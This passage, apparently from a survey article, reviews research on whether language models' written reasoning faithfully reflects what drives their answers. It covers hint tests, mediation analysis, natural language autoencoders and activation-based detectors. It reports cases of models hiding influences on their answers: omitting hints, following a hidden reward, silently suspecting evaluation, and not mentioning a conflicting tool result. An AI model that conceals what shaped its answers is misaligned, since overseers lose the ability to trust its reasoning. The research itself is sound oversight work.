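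These results date from April 2025 and describe models now several generations old. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six types of hint on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by type of hint, and the two types acknowledged least had rates of 35.5% and 53.9%.

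The rate also depends on who judges the text. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Judges can disagree, for example, about a text that mentions the hint only to reject it. Some of the difference between the 2025 and 2026 figures may therefore come from the judging.

Both studies used multiple-choice questions with artificial hints. Anthropic notes that its questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning, so models may disclose more on tasks that require it.

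### When a hint affects the steps without appearing in them

Zaman and Srivastava accept that models often fail to mention hints. In their tests of three small Llama and Gemma models, at least 80% of the texts written after a model switched to the hinted answer did not mention the hint. They dispute what this means and ran other tests on the same texts.

In one test, researchers replaced all of a model's written reasoning with three dots. If the model then changed its answer, the text had mattered. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in about 60% for Llama 3.2 3B with one type of hint. In another test, they trained the model to forget one written step at a time and checked whether its answer changed when it answered without writing any reasoning. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the texts they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.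 Gemma did better on the first test and worse on the second.

The tests disagree partly because they measure different things. A hint test checks whether the text omits something that influenced the answer, whereas replacing the text tests whether the model used it. A text can therefore pass either test and fail the other. An unchanged answer after replacement doesn't prove that the model ignored the original text, because backup pathways can produce the same answer.

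Zaman and Srivastava also tried to separate incomplete texts from unfaithful ones by sampling. They generated 128 texts per question and kept the *n* texts in which the model switched to the hinted answer. If *c* of these mention the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen texts does so is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* texts from *n*. With the professor hint and *k* = 16, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma and below 50% for the two Llama models. It hardly rose with more samples when the hint was in metadata or in black squares that marked the answer. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since a model that can name the hint when it gets more attempts was probably leaving it out for brevity.

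This is weak evidence because the "larger budget" they describe consists of more texts, not longer ones, and the chance of finding a mention can never fall as *k* grows. If only 10 of 100 texts mentioned the hint, the chance of finding a mention among 16 of them would be 84%, but a user who read a single text would miss the hint nine times out of ten. They reply that if mentions were random, the curves would rise similarly for all hints, but the curves would also differ if a model mentioned professors more often than metadata.

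Their mediation analysis is more informative. A hint can influence the answer directly or by changing the text that the model writes first. To separate these effects, they combined prompts and texts from different runs:

- The **direct effect** is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when the prompt contains the hint but the text comes from a run without it.
- The **indirect effect** is the change when the prompt has no hint but the text comes from a run with it.

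Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% without the hint or the text from the hinted run, 30% with only the hint, and 40% with only the text. The direct effect is then 20 points and the indirect effect is 30 points. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though they used only texts that did not mention the hint. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect for metadata hints, and the reverse was usually true for black squares. In Qwen3-32B, texts written after a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

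So the text often carries part of the hint's influence and therefore serves as working state. The text could still be a rationalisation, as could Claude's cosine of 0.8.

Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that their measure can't tell two cases apart, and this is its most important limit for the question of lossiness. In the first case, a model uses several pathways, only one of which involves the hint, and writes down a different one. In the second, it has a single pathway that depends on the hint, and doesn't mention the hint. The first is a lossy report, while the second may be a rationalisation.

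Their automated judge was also unreliable. It agreed with human annotators 80% of the time but caught only 31% of the texts that the annotators thought acknowledged the hint. The main findings held when they kept only texts containing none of the hint's words.

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes existing faithfulness measures as proxies, because there is no gold standard to check them against. It suggests that studying the model's internals could help.

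### Turning internal activity into words

A hint test can find only the causes that researchers planted. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for other causes by training models to describe a language model's internal activity in ordinary language. They applied the method to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

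A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the vector at one token, taken from a single layer, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the squared distance between the original vector *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ*. The researchers report the result as

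1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where *h̄* is the average vector. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. The researchers kept the descriptions readable by first training both parts on summaries that another Claude model had written. To check whether the two parts had developed a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

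One experiment found a cause that Claude had left out. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though descriptions of its internal activity did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted both versions into vectors, and added the difference to Claude's activity. This made Claude give odd numbers more often than a random change to its activity did. The result suggests that the description had identified something that influenced the answer, although the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to recur in the public version of the model.

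The researchers also searched for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions showed such signs for more than 5% of responses, and on seven of those ten, Claude never wrote down any suspicion. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4%, which the researchers treat as the background rate. On one evaluation, however, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than Claude's text did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, and even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion contained no sign of it.

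A description of internal activity is a summary, so it can also be lossy or false. A score of 0.6 to 0.8 means 20% to 40% of the variation in the vectors is missing from the reconstruction. The score doesn't measure how much each part of the vector matters, and a small part could decide the answer. Because each description covers one token at one layer, it can't show how the model combined pathways or what algorithm it used.

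The descriptions also contain invented details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one included a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors were common and did not become rarer with training. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the input, which is visible. Testing claims about what the model was computing requires other evidence, such as an intervention. The verbalizer may also infer something that the vector doesn't contain, much as a powerful probe can compute a sum itself.

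### Tracking activity across a whole text

Two other studies follow internal activity over an entire piece of written reasoning and try to detect when the text is unfaithful.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used the Jacobian lens in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. For each layer, the lens estimates how changing that layer's vector tends to affect the final layer at the same and later tokens, and translates the effect into words that the model becomes more likely to produce. They divided each text into five phases and recorded activity at the ends of sentences and clauses. They then compared faithful and unfaithful texts on the same question to find words whose directions distinguished the two groups. A simple classifier predicted whether a text was faithful from how strongly the activity matched these words and how the match changed across layers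 and phases.

They also placed the words of the visible text in the same coordinates as the internal activity, so they could track both together. On one set of questions, the text and the internal activity followed more similar paths when the text was faithful, especially towards the end.

The classifier uses only internal activity. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts, was about 0.75 with Qwen3-4B and 0.74 with Llama 3.1 8B. Guessing would give 0.5, and the best alternative method for each model scored about 0.65. Accuracy was highest on questions with planted hints (0.85 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama) and lowest on biomedical questions (0.64 and 0.62).

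Wang and colleagues fed each finished text to Qwen or Llama and recorded that model's activity, but other models had written most of the texts. For those texts, the method measures how one model processes another's reasoning, so it can't reveal a pathway that existed only in the model that wrote the text. On the questions with planted hints, the label "faithful" also meant that the text acknowledged the hint, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise such texts by their wording.

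In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) avoided the first problem by tracing Llama 3.1 8B, the model that had generated the texts. Their method builds a small attribution graph for each sentence. To save computation, it traces only tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the rest of the sentence or what followed. This cut the number of traced tokens by more than 60%. An earlier method that traced every token ran out of memory on two of the four question sets.

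A neural network compresses each sentence's graph into a vector, which represents the internal side. The external side is the average activity at the sentence's tokens in layer 15. The method links the sentences on each side into a larger graph and measures the distance between the two graphs, combining differences in the content of matching sentences with differences in how the sentences depend on one another. It labels the text unfaithful if the distance is above a threshold.

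Accuracy was 69% to 78% on the four question sets, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that judged the text alone. Of the two parts of the distance, differences in content correlated mainly with texts that justified an answer chosen in advance (0.58), and differences in dependence correlated mainly with chains whose steps did not really connect (0.61).

The external side also comes from the model's activity, so despite its name, it isn't the text as a person would understand it. Shen and colleagues trained the method to give small distances to texts that human annotators had labelled faithful and large distances to the others, so the distance isn't an independent measurement of unfaithfulness. The annotators judged by visible signs, which can't reveal an unwritten pathway like the one in the bus example, so even a detector that matched their labels perfectly could miss it.

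### One answer, three questions

A case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows what each method could contribute. In a test of Opus 4.6, the user gave Claude an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict.

We can ask whether the reply omitted the cause of the 491, whether it gave a false cause, and whether the 492 in the text mattered. Of the methods in this table, the researchers used only the autoencoder on this case. The other rows list what the other methods could show.

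| Method | Was a cause omitted? | Was a false cause given? | Did the written step matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint test | Can't tell, because Claude did not adopt the planted 492 | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Changing the text, including mediation analysis | Can't name an internal cause | Can't tell | Yes or no, by changing the 492 and measuring the effect on the answer |
| Natural language autoencoder | Suggests that Claude had worked out 491 before it used the tool | Only if someone compares the description with the reply | Not without an intervention |
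| Internal trajectories (Wang and colleagues) | Gives one score and names no cause | Gives the same score | Can't tell |
| Circuit-based distance (Shen and colleagues) | Gives one score and names no cause | A large difference in content may suggest it | Can't tell |

If Claude's reply gave only the number, it omitted the earlier calculation. If it presented 491 as the tool's result, it also misstated where the number came from. We would have to read the reply to tell which happened, because the autoencoder can't distinguish the two cases.

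Some of the descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer. The researchers therefore think Claude had registered the conflict rather than planned to deceive.

They checked the main finding with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude read the problem, before it called the tool, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active at the tool's result. Both contributed when Claude wrote its answer, but the features for 91 had more influence. The tool's 492 therefore seems to have mattered a little, even though it didn't change the answer. A direct test would be to suppress the features for 91 and see whether Claude then reports 492.
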